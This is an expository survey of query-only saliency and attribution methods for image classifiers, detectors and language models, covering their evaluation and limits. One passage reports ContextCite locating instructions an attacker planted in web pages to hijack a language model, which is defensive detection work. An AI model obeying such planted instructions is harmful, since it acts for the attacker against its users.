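Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, report more accurate explanations than FastSHAP's, but their method, ViaSHAP, trains a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. The new classifier computes a score for every part and class, then adds up the scores to make its prediction. Its training loss combines the prediction error with a Shapley regression like FastSHAP's, except that the regression uses the new classifier's own outputs for masked inputs instead of an existing classifier's.

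On 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as XGBoost, a leading method for such data. For images, Alkhatib and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used FastSHAP to explain the same models. With the ResNet-18 version, removing the half of the image that ViaSHAP ranked highest reduced the accuracy score to 0.61, compared with 0.76 using FastSHAP's ranking. Keeping only the top half gave scores of 0.99 with ViaSHAP and 0.95 with FastSHAP.

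The comparison gives ViaSHAP an advantage because the models were trained to fit their outputs to ViaSHAP's scores, while FastSHAP can adjust only its explanation. The proofs by Alkhatib and colleagues assume that the regression error falls to zero, which is possible only if the output for every masked input is exactly the sum of the visible parts' scores. A model like the goldfish classifier could never reach zero error, because it uses the head and tail together. Training therefore discourages interactions between parts, which may make the model easier to explain but also changes how it works.

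ViaSHAP suits a developer who can choose the model. Someone with only query access could train it to imitate the provider's classifier, but it would then explain the imitation rather than the classifier itself.

### Unfamiliar inputs, outdated explainers and hidden codes

A one-pass explainer returns a map for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier and an explainer on restaurant reviews and tested them on film reviews. The explainer's rank correlation with permutation sampling was about 0.50, slightly better than the 0.46 of KernelSHAP with 100 queries. Yang and colleagues still advise against relying on such explanations without checking them. The test was also fairly mild, because the two kinds of review share much of their emotional vocabulary.

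An explainer can miss rare evidence even in familiar data. Yang and colleagues suggest that theirs may miss rare but important words. An image explainer could similarly overlook a watermark that decides the classification in one photograph out of 10,000, because missing it barely affects the training loss. Someone looking for unexpected shortcuts would want to find these cases.

An explainer also becomes outdated when a provider changes the classifier without notice because, as Yang and colleagues note, each explained model needs its own training set. To detect a change, a user can resend a fixed set of, say, 100 images every week and compare the outputs with the saved ones. FastSHAP also allows a check that needs no extra queries, since the surrogate's output for each complete image should match the classifier's latest output for it. Neither check detects a new version that gives the same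 outputs but relies on different image features.

An explainer trained together with the network that classifies the masked images can learn to encode the prediction in its choice of mask, a problem *Have We Learned to Explain?* warned about. This design might well appeal to someone with only query access, because it doesn't need the black-box classifier's outputs for masked images.

FastSHAP avoids this by training the surrogate on random masks before training the explainer, so the surrogate can't learn a code from the explainer's masks. CXPlain and the noisy-target method fix their targets in advance, so a code would not help their explainers. If an explainer did learn together with its predictor, a separate evaluation network trained on random masks could expose the code, because that network would not have learned to link irrelevant patches to particular classes.

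### Checking a map with a few fresh queries

Schwab and Karlen estimate a map's uncertainty by training several explainers on random resamples of the training images. The final map is the median of their scores, and a wide spread means that a part's score is uncertain. On handwritten digits, the spread among as few as five explainers correlated with errors in the ranking, and the correlation was stronger with larger ensembles. This needs no further queries, but all the explainers learn from the same targets, so a bias in those targets can produce a narrow spread around a wrong score.

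New queries provide evidence that doesn't depend on the training. Yang and colleagues combine the trained explainer's scores with a few rounds of permutation sampling on the text in question, counting the explainer as one additional round. (Their published formula divides by one round too few, which makes the scores too large but doesn't affect the ranking.) On restaurant reviews, the rank correlation with the reference was:

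| Orders sampled | Permutation sampling alone | Combined with the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The explainer helps most when the user can run only two or three orders, but even two orders take almost 400 queries for an image with 196 superpixels.

Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer queries. For the polar bear, FastSHAP's map would give the bear and the snow 0.25 each. Greying out the snow lowers the output from 1 to 0, while greying out the bear leaves it at 1, so two queries are enough to show that the classifier relies on the snow. Some fills, such as white, could pass for snow, so it is worth repeating both queries with a second fill.

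## How can one tell whether a saliency map is faithful to the classifier?

Greying out the snow behind a polar bear is a good test only if the classifier treats grey as the absence of snow. Removing part of an image always puts something else in its place, such as Dabkowski and Gal's green patch, which suggests grass, and the classifier may respond to the replacement instead of to the missing content.

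One way to check a baseline is to give the classifier an image that contains only the baseline. If the baseline carried no information, the classifier would assign all classes about the same probability. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the network confidently predicted some class for most of the baselines they checked this way.

A baseline can also leave too much of the original image visible. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour, as the LIME software does by default, hid less from the classifier than filling them all with any single colour. The problem grew with the number of superpixels, because smaller superpixels are more uniform in colour.

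### The baseline can decide which method wins

The deletion score also needs a baseline, so the choice of baseline affects the comparison of explainers as well as the maps. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for over 15 explainers on a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 baselines included noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The explainers' ranking changed so much between baselines that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

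This happens even with a classifier that simply adds up weighted pixel values. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 2. Setting the first pixel to zero changes the output by 0.9, and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.2. If the baseline instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the average changes are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second pixel now matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, a zero baseline makes RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients optimal on the deletion score, while the noise baseline makes plain gradient saliency optimal. All of these methods describe the linear model correctly, but the first three measure the effect of setting a pixel to zero, while the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the pixel.

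A more realistic fill can make a faithful map score poorly. A generative model could replace a hidden region with plausible content based on the rest of the photograph. But if a classifier identifies huskies by the snow around them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow. The classifier's output then stays the same, and a map that correctly marked the snow gets a poor score. If the generative model also replaces the dog with snow, it adds evidence for the husky class.

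Picard and colleagues propose a baseline image designed for each network to bring the activations just before the final layer close to zero. It removes information better than existing baselines that are equally unfamiliar to the network. But computing it requires the network's activations and gradients, so someone with query-only access can't use it.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. RISE's deletion score on ResNet50 was 0.108 in its original paper, but *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports 0.411 for the same method, architecture and dataset, and 0.256 with a modified version of the score.

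### Tests on unfamiliar images

The classifier may become less confident simply because a masked photograph is unlike its training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates this by including random noise among the maps it compares, and finds that both isolated leftover pixels and the loss of information contribute to the drop in the deletion curve. A low deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful unless deleting pixels in random order scores much worse on the same images.

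Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar an altered image was by its distance, inside the network, from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. The deletion score came mostly from images close to the training data, because most of the area under its curve comes from the early steps, when the image is still nearly complete.

The insertion ranking changed much less with the baseline, but that may not make it more trustworthy. Picard and colleagues suspect it was stable because the insertion test starts from a very unfamiliar image, so a map scores well if its top pixels quickly make the image look normal again. This is related to, but different from, finding the evidence for a class.

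Another difficulty is that the test often repeats what the explainer did. RISE blacks out random regions and records the effect, and the deletion test then blacks out the regions that RISE ranked highest. A good score shows that RISE correctly predicted how the classifier responds to black patches, which is of limited use if the classifier treats black patches as evidence for something. It is fairer to score a map with a baseline that its explainer did not use, as Cai and Wunder did when they added a noise fill to their comparison.

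### Retraining on masked images

The ROAR (Remove and Retrain) test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new classifier on the result, so that the classifier being tested has seen masked images. Phang and colleagues used it as their first check. A sharp drop in accuracy means that the new classifier could not find the deleted information elsewhere in the images.

However, the pattern of deleted pixels can itself reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which an object is either on the left or on the right. A perfect map marks the object, so the test deletes it and leaves a hole in the same place. The new classifier can read the answer from the hole's position, so accuracy doesn't drop and the perfect map appears worthless.

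They express this in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the pattern of deleted pixels and $x'$ is the image after deletion. The test measures the left-hand side, but only the first term on the right describes the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the pattern. The last term would offset the second, but falls to zero if the new classifier can identify exactly which pixels are missing, as it can when they all have the same colour.

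The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the deletion patterns, without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy with the patterns from one explainer, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete images.

Their alternative, ROAD, hides the holes by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. This made the test much more consistent. When the holes were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of eight explainers obtained by deleting the most important pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking obtained by deleting the least important first. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the rankings with this fill, so Rong and colleagues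 recommend omitting it, which cuts the time to evaluate one explainer from 65 minutes to about half a minute.

The new fill has the same weakness as a generative model, though, since it will fill a hole in the middle of a snowfield with something like snow. In addition, all eight explainers used gradients, so the experiments don't show how ROAD would rank methods such as RISE or LIME.

A more basic problem with retraining, whatever fill is used, is that it tests a different classifier. For the classifier that detects polar bears by the snow around them, a correct map marks the snow. ROAR deletes the snow from all the training images, and the new classifier learns to recognise the bears instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map fails the test. ROAR measures whether a map marks all the useful information in the dataset, but a classifier may rely on only a small part of it.

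### Evaluation models and planted shortcuts

An evaluation model is a second network that takes the classifier's place in the deletion and insertion tests. Like FastSHAP's surrogate, it is trained on randomly masked images, so the masked images in the tests are not unfamiliar to it, and the classifier doesn't have to be retrained. Random masks carry no information about the class, so the evaluation model can't learn to predict the class from the mask patterns.

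But it also shares the surrogate's weakness when bears and snow always appear together. Its output stays at 1 whether the snow or the bear is deleted first, so the correct map and one that wrongly marks the bear get the same score.

A researcher who plants a shortcut in the training data can know in advance what a faithful saliency map should mark. For example, they might add a small coloured square to every training photograph of one class, train a classifier, and see whether an explainer marks the square. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar when they trained a classifier on photographs of wolves with snow in the background. Karakaya and Ercetin's simulated classifier, which responded only to a rectangle around an astronaut's face, provides a more certain test because its formula specifies exactly what it uses.

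The researcher still has to confirm that a trained network learned the shortcut, for example by adding the square to photographs of other classes and checking that the prediction changes. Even then, the network could also have learned to use other features, such as ears, so a map that misses the square is wrong, but one that marks both the square and an ear may be right.

A planted shortcut is usually much easier to find than a natural one. A coloured square has sharp edges, fits inside a few superpixels and works without the rest of the image, so even single-patch occlusion should detect it. Finding such squares is weak evidence that an explainer can find two features that matter only in combination, or a texture that covers the whole background. The test also needs a specially trained classifier, so an auditor can't apply it to a provider's existing one.

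### Finding the object is a different task

Comparing maps with hand-drawn object boxes has the same weakness as the pointing game. If a classifier relies on snow to recognize a bear, a faithful map highlights the snow and gets no credit, while a map that highlights the bear gets full marks even though it hides this reliance.

A comparison in Dabkowski and Gal's paper unintentionally shows that agreement with human-drawn boxes does not measure faithfulness. Their masking model for ResNet-50 had a localisation error of 36.7%, while a fully supervised network trained on human-drawn boxes had a slightly lower error of 34.3%. If boxes measured faithfulness, the supervised network would be the better explainer of ResNet-50, although its training had nothing to do with ResNet-50.

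### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

Factories that use a classifier to find defective products often show its saliency maps to engineers, who need to know whether the classifier relies on the defect. Jia and colleagues tested whether explainers with access to a network's internals can be trusted to show this. They used RISE with 4,000 masks per image as a control, because RISE treats every network the same way.

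Their main dataset, WM-811K, contains 172,950 labelled maps of semiconductor wafers in nine classes, such as "scratch" or "edge ring". Each map is 64 by 64 pixels and shows which chips are defective. Jia and colleagues trained four networks three times each. They used Grad-CAM on DenseNet121, on a ResNet18 with added attention modules, and on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid of features. For ViT-Tiny, a standard vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. The comparison with RISE used one trained copy of each network and 198 test images:

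| Network | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, internal explainer | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, internal explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.091 | 0.486 | 0.858 | 0.531 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.130 | 0.544 | 0.823 | 0.501 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.096 | 0.432 | 0.823 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.093 | 0.221 | 0.818 | 0.689 |

RISE scored about equally well on all four networks, so most of the difference between ViT-Tiny and the others must come from the internal explainers. Without the control, ViT-Tiny might seem much easier to explain. Removing pixels in random order gave a deletion score of 0.498 on ResNet18 and 0.508 on DenseNet121, so Grad-CAM did no better than chance on either network. Its maps for ResNet18 highlighted the upper left corner of nearly every wafer, regardless of the defect.

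Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage on such small images, because Swin-Tiny's last feature grid has only 2 by 2 cells for a wafer map, so the saliency map could hardly be precise. RISE had an advantage, because both its masks and the deletion test set pixels to zero. Zero is a sensible baseline here, since it stands for the area outside the wafer, but the choice of baseline strongly affects the results. When Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with blur instead of zeros, ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet18 moved from third place to first. They ran this check only for the internal explainers, so it's unclear how much of RISE's lead depends on the zero baseline.

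Internal access did help on MVTec AD, a dataset of larger colour photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts. The networks, which had already learned from ImageNet, only had to distinguish good products from defective ones. The dataset includes outlines of the defects, so Jia and colleagues also measured how well each map overlapped with them (higher is better). The test used 200 photographs of defective products and one training run per network:

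| Network | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, internal | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, internal | Overlap, RISE | Overlap, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.886 | 0.413 | 0.905 | 0.846 | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 | 0.509 | 0.927 | 0.909 | 0.162 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.671 | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.206 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.656 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.855 | 0.116 | 0.244 |

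Grad-CAM beat RISE on deletion for the three networks it explained, by a wide margin for two of them. The insertion scores agree with the deletion scores only for DenseNet121, where Grad-CAM's lead on insertion is tiny. Judging faithfulness by overlap with the defect outlines would reverse the deletion result for all four networks. RISE matched the defects better wherever it had the worse deletion score, and attention rollout had the best overlap of all despite the worst deletion score among the internal explainers.

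Jia and colleagues are not certain why RISE did so badly on these photographs. Making its grid of masks finer didn't help consistently, but a finer grid has more cells to score, and they did not test more masks. Grad-CAM probably benefited from the larger images, on which Swin-Tiny's last grid has 8 by 8 cells. The baseline is another possible reason, since a black patch on a carpet may look like damage. If so, the classifier would keep predicting "defective" whichever part of the photograph RISE hid. Jia and colleagues list RISE's fill value among the settings they did not test.

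### Bilodeau's impossibility theorem

All the tests so far need some way of removing pixels, which is a practical problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask the more theoretical question of what a user can conclude about a classifier from the scores alone. In their setting, the user wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature, for example whether the output changes at all.

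The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the classifier's output for the image minus its average output for the baseline, which is the efficiency axiom of Shapley values. It is linear if, whenever the classifier is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

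The setting must also meet three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value. The baseline must include values outside the range that interests the user. The set of possible classifiers must include ones that behave in any given way within this range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

For an example, take a classifier that depends only on the brightness of one patch, which is currently 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The output is 0.6 and the baseline is black. Since no other feature matters, completeness fixes the patch's score at 0.6 minus the output for black. Here are four possible classifiers:

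| Output for a black patch | Output as brightness goes from 0.4 to 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Stays at 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Stays at 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |

The score can be zero or 0.5 whether or not the classifier responds to small changes. It depends on how the classifier responds at black, which is far from the brightness levels the user asked about.

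Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a user who applies some rule to the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour. Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of recognising one kind, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of recognising the other. For every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 50% on both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

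The guarantee has to hold for the worst classifier in the set, and the scores might be more reliable on real ones. But even for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the score disagreed with the true direction of the effect between 25% and 50% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

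The image tests involved single pixels and brightness changes of up to 10% of the range, which is not what most people use a saliency map for. The theorem also doesn't directly cover features with two states, such as a superpixel that is either visible or hidden. But the two goldfish classifiers had identical Shapley values even though only one responded to the tail alone, so the scores can be ambiguous in that case too. The theorem doesn't apply to RISE and LIME because their scores need not add up to the required total, but LIME's results on images show that a method outside the theorem can still be unreliable.

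The theorem shows that a user can't infer how the classifier behaves just because an attribution method has both properties. Sarpong and Commey misread it as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at the same time, but Shapley values have both. Their description is closer to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

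### What direct queries can still answer

The theorem limits what a user can learn from the scores, not from the classifier. Anyone who wants to know how the output responds to a feature can change the feature and look. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the output can't change too abruptly. Suppose a user tries $n$ random values of one feature within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$. The chance of detecting it is at least

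$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the output can change. A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. With $L = 1$, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of finding a 1% change in output when the feature moves by up to 5%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features can change independently. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%. Changing all ten pixels together takes far fewer queries, but it could miss an effect that appears only when some of them change. The formula also requires a value for $L$, which someone with query-only access can't verify.

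Direct queries are therefore best for answering a specific question, such as whether the prediction changes when the watermark is removed or whether darkening one patch raises the output. They don't show which region to test. A saliency map can suggest regions even if its scores are unreliable, because the user can then check each one with a query.

The check can also use unedited photographs. For the polar bears, Dabkowski and Gal suggest finding photographs of snow without bears and of bears without snow, and measuring the classifier's performance on each set. This avoids the baseline problem, although such photographs may be hard to find and may differ from the originals in other ways. A model's owner can deliberately make query-based explanations misleading, and Sarpong and Commey count such manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods.

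### Do maps help people predict or correct a classifier?

A faithful map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. The most direct test would be to show people some images with maps, ask them to predict the classifier's output for new images, and compare their accuracy with that of a group that saw no maps or random ones. The user studies of query-only explainers described so far measured other things.

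In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, people rated maps from the paper's modified version of occlusion higher than maps from ordinary occlusion for satisfaction, understanding and trust. The largest difference was in trust, at two standard deviations. But people can't tell from a map alone whether it is faithful, and a wrong map that they trust for its appearance is worse than no map. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps looked smooth and plausible but ranked pixels no better than chance.

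In the wolf and husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues, more students mentioned snow after seeing LIME's maps. This is better evidence because there was a right answer. However, the same students judged the classifier before and after seeing the maps, and there was no control group, so some might have become suspicious just from looking at the photographs again. The experiment also ended once they had noticed the problem.

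The same paper tests correction, but with text. People without machine-learning expertise used LIME's explanations of a text classifier to choose words the classifier should ignore. After it was retrained without these words, the classifier was more accurate on a separate set of documents. This result may not carry over to saliency maps, because deleting a word is much simpler than making an image classifier ignore snow, which would probably require new photographs.

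## Where are query-only explainers used?

Query-only explainers are mostly for people who can't get gradients, because a developer with full access to a network can compute a Grad-CAM map in a few hundredths of a second. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. A hospital may run a diagnostic product whose vendor doesn't give it access to the network, and outside auditors often have no more access than a customer. Some engineers have all the weights but still lack a usable gradient because their system has a non-differentiable step. For example, a question-answering system may first choose which documents to read, and a tiny change in the question usually doesn't change that choice.

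Software for these users is easy to find. Amazon's cloud service SageMaker Clarify offers KernelSHAP explanations, and the SHAP library is free. But the availability of software doesn't show who relies on the explanations or whether they lead to better decisions. The published evidence consists mainly of research demonstrations on public datasets, including the factory inspection study by Jia and colleagues and all the image and text experiments below.

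### A score for every detected box

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label. RISE can't explain such a box directly, because the detector returns a changing list of boxes instead of one probability. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) solved this with D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. D-RISE hides random parts of the image as RISE does, but weights each mask by how well the detector still finds the box being explained.

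For a target box $t$ and a box $j$ that the detector proposes for the masked image, the match is

$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j.$$

The first factor is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The second compares their class probabilities. The third is the detector's confidence that box $j$ contains an object, and D-RISE omits this factor for detectors that don't report it. D-RISE computes the match for every proposed box and uses the highest value as the mask's weight.

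Suppose the target is a "goldfish" box of 100 by 100 pixels. For one masked image, the detector proposes a box of the same size 20 pixels to the right, with a probability of 0.8 for goldfish and 0.2 for carp, and a confidence of 0.9. Its match is $0.67 \times 0.97 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. A second proposal fits the target exactly but has a probability of 0.1 for goldfish and 0.9 for carp, so with the same confidence its match is 0.10. The mask's weight is the larger of the two, 0.58. D-RISE multiplies the factors, so a box has to match in both place and class to score highly.

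D-RISE typically runs the detector on 5,000 masked copies of an image, using masks made from a 16 by 16 grid. On a V100 graphics card, this took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The same set of masks can be used to explain every box in the image.

On MSCOCO photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two methods that need gradients, using YOLOv3:

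| Method | Pointing game | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.730 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.076 | 0.405 |

The setup of this comparison favors D-RISE. Both competing methods explain only a box's class probability, not its position, and the deletion and insertion scores use D-RISE's own measure of a match. Even so, D-RISE barely beats gradient saliency on deletion.

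D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector missed, since the user can supply any target. In one photograph, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, yet the map for the missing box highlighted the backpack's straps. The detector may have picked up this evidence and lost it at a later step. This is uncertain, though, because every map has a brightest region, even when all the weights behind it are tiny.

A planted shortcut gives firmer evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues added a blue dot to the corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images and trained a detector on them. When they moved the dot onto the background, the model detected a hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. Natural shortcuts are usually harder to find. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) still describes research on explaining detectors as limited.

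A customer of a hosted detector may not be able to run D-RISE in full, because the method uses all the proposed boxes and their class probabilities, including the weak and overlapping boxes that the detector later discards. If the service returns only the final boxes, a box that falls just below the cut-off disappears, and its match score drops to zero instead of declining gradually.

### Pathology slides

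*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* points out that masking methods work with vendors' sealed products, but that methods like RISE need thousands of queries per slide. A pathology slide scanned at full resolution can hold a billion pixels or more, and a billion pixels make about 20,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels. On hardware that processes 1,000 tiles a second, one query takes 20 seconds and 4,000 masks take 22 hours. The vendor could save most of this time by storing each tile's features and repeating only the last step of the computation, but a hospital can't do this because the sealed product doesn't give it access to the features.

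The baseline is also a difficulty, because a black patch on a slide looks like missing tissue and can distort the map. Filling the gap with healthy tissue from the same slide would look more natural. The map would then show how replacing suspicious tissue with healthy tissue affects the classifier's output, which may be closer to what a pathologist wants to know.

The review surveys more than 100 studies and finds that most explanation methods in this field depend on a particular model's internals, so query-only methods are a minority. Specialists disagree about whether hospitals need explanations at all. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology treated accuracy and performance on new data as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. According to the review, explanations aren't always necessary, but they matter more when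 a tool is new or a decision carries high risk.

It also separates two tests that people easily confuse: whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and whether that region makes sense to a pathologist. A map that marks the edge of the slide might pass the first test and fail the second. That would be valuable for a hospital to know, because it would mean the product relies on something other than tissue. Covering the edge and querying the product again to check this takes one query instead of 4,000.

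### Hiding a concept in many images

Someone who wants to know whether a model relies on ties or snow in general would have to inspect a large number of saliency maps. Hide and Seek, which Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, published in October 2026, instead tests a named concept across many images:

1. A vision-language model, which represents images and texts as comparable lists of numbers, picks the 50 images that best match the concept's name.
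2. The same model compares each patch of those images with the name and marks the patches that match unusually well, about 7% of them.
3. Hide and Seek fills the marked patches with blur, black, noise or one of four other baselines, whichever best removes the concept according to the vision-language model.
4. It queries the model under study with the original and the masked image, and records the drop in output.

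The concept's score is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. This takes 100 queries per concept. In one timing test on an A100 graphics card, the queries took 6 of the 238 seconds. The rest was spent finding and hiding the concepts, which the user doesn't have to repeat for a second model.

On photographs of celebrities, Hide and Seek's scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 with reference scores for three classifiers. Two older methods, one of which reads the classifier's internals, reached 0.32 at most. However, the reference scores also came from hiding the concept and measuring the drop, so this test favours Hide and Seek. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and ran another experiment to address it.

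They then applied the method to ten captioning models, including GPT-4o. The output was the total probability of male words in the caption minus that of female words. Of 79 kinds of object, ties were among the 20 most male-associated for nine of the ten models, and cakes were among the 20 most female-associated for seven. The evidence is weaker for objects such as umbrellas and carrots, which appeared in a top 20 for six models. If each list of 20 were random, one or two of the 79 objects would reach six.

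The other demonstration concerns PRUE, a network that outlines crop fields from two satellite images of the same area, one taken at planting and one at harvest. Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in either image alone had almost no effect, but hiding them in both lowered the predicted probability of a field. Tokas and colleagues conclude that PRUE has learned that these areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image provides enough evidence on its own, as with the photograph of two goldfish.

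Hide and Seek only works for concepts with a location in the image, so it can't test for lighting. It also depends on the vision-language model to find the right patches. If that model confuses two concepts, the method may hide the wrong one, and the score will be for a different concept from the one named.

### Turning a reply into a number

Text classifiers return class probabilities, so LIME can delete words from a text just as it hides superpixels. A language model that writes its own replies is harder to explain, because the explainer needs a number that shows how much the reply changed. It has three main options:

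| Number | What the service must return | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer | A probability for each allowed answer | Suits only short, fixed lists of answers |
| Probability of the original reply | A probability for each token of a reply that the user supplies | Many hosted services don't provide this |
| Similarity of the new reply to the original | Text only | Depends on how a second model judges similarity |

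A token is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole reply $R$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $r_1, \dots, r_\ell$, given the prompt and the tokens before each one:

$$P(R) = \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} p(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

If the tokens in a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reply has a probability of 0.36. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the second token's probability to 0.2, the reply's probability falls to 0.09, although the model might still write something very similar.

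This requires the service to evaluate the original reply under the altered prompt. A service that reports only the few most likely tokens at each position may not be enough, because the original token can drop off that list. Some methods need more access than their names suggest. *MASE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls its text explainer model-agnostic, but the explainer adds noise to the numerical representation of each word inside the model, which a customer who can only send text can't do.

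Small effects are harder to measure when a service doesn't return probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.7, and deleting one sentence from the input lowers this to 0.6. If the service returns probabilities, two queries reveal the difference. If it returns only randomly sampled answers, it takes about 180 queries with the sentence and 180 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If it always returns the most likely answer, the user gets "yes" every time, so no number of queries will reveal the difference.

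### Finding the sentences behind a reply

Language models often answer questions about documents that a user or a search tool has put in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences in those documents that caused a particular statement in the reply. These may differ from the sentences that support the statement. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it.

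ContextCite deletes a random selection of sentences, half of them on average, records the probability of the original statement, and repeats this with new selections. It converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any real value. It then fits a weighted sum with Lasso, the sparse regression that LIME also used. Deleting a sentence requires no baseline, since a text with one sentence missing usually still reads like a text, although a later "it" may no longer have anything to refer to.

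ContextCite needs few queries because usually only a handful of sentences matter. In one example, two of the prompt's 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect, and 32 queries were enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat every other method they tried, including gradients, attention weights and deleting each sentence separately. Using more queries, up to 256, could improve it further.

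ContextCite may help find instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page for a language model to obey. In one experiment, when such attacks succeeded, it ranked the planted instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. These instructions are designed to have a strong influence, so they are easier to find than a sentence that the model has slightly misread.

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed statement, which limits its use with hosted models. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method that can also work with text alone. It compares the model's reply to an altered prompt with the original reply, using measures such as BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning.

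To save queries, MExGen first scores whole sentences and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME uses a fixed number of queries per part, for example ten. At that rate, an article of 30 sentences would need 300 queries. Dividing the top three sentences into eight phrases each would leave 51 parts, which would take another 510 queries. If every sentence had eight phrases, scoring all 240 from the start would take 2,400. Like coarse-to-fine searches of images, this method can miss evidence that appears twice.

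Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text. The scores measure how much the output changes as an explainer's top-ranked words are removed, up to 20% of the text, so higher is better:

| Task and model | Access | MExGen (LIME version) | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | Probabilities | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| News summaries, DistilBart | Probabilities | 13.5 | 9.7 |
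| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | Text only | 21.3 | 20.0 |
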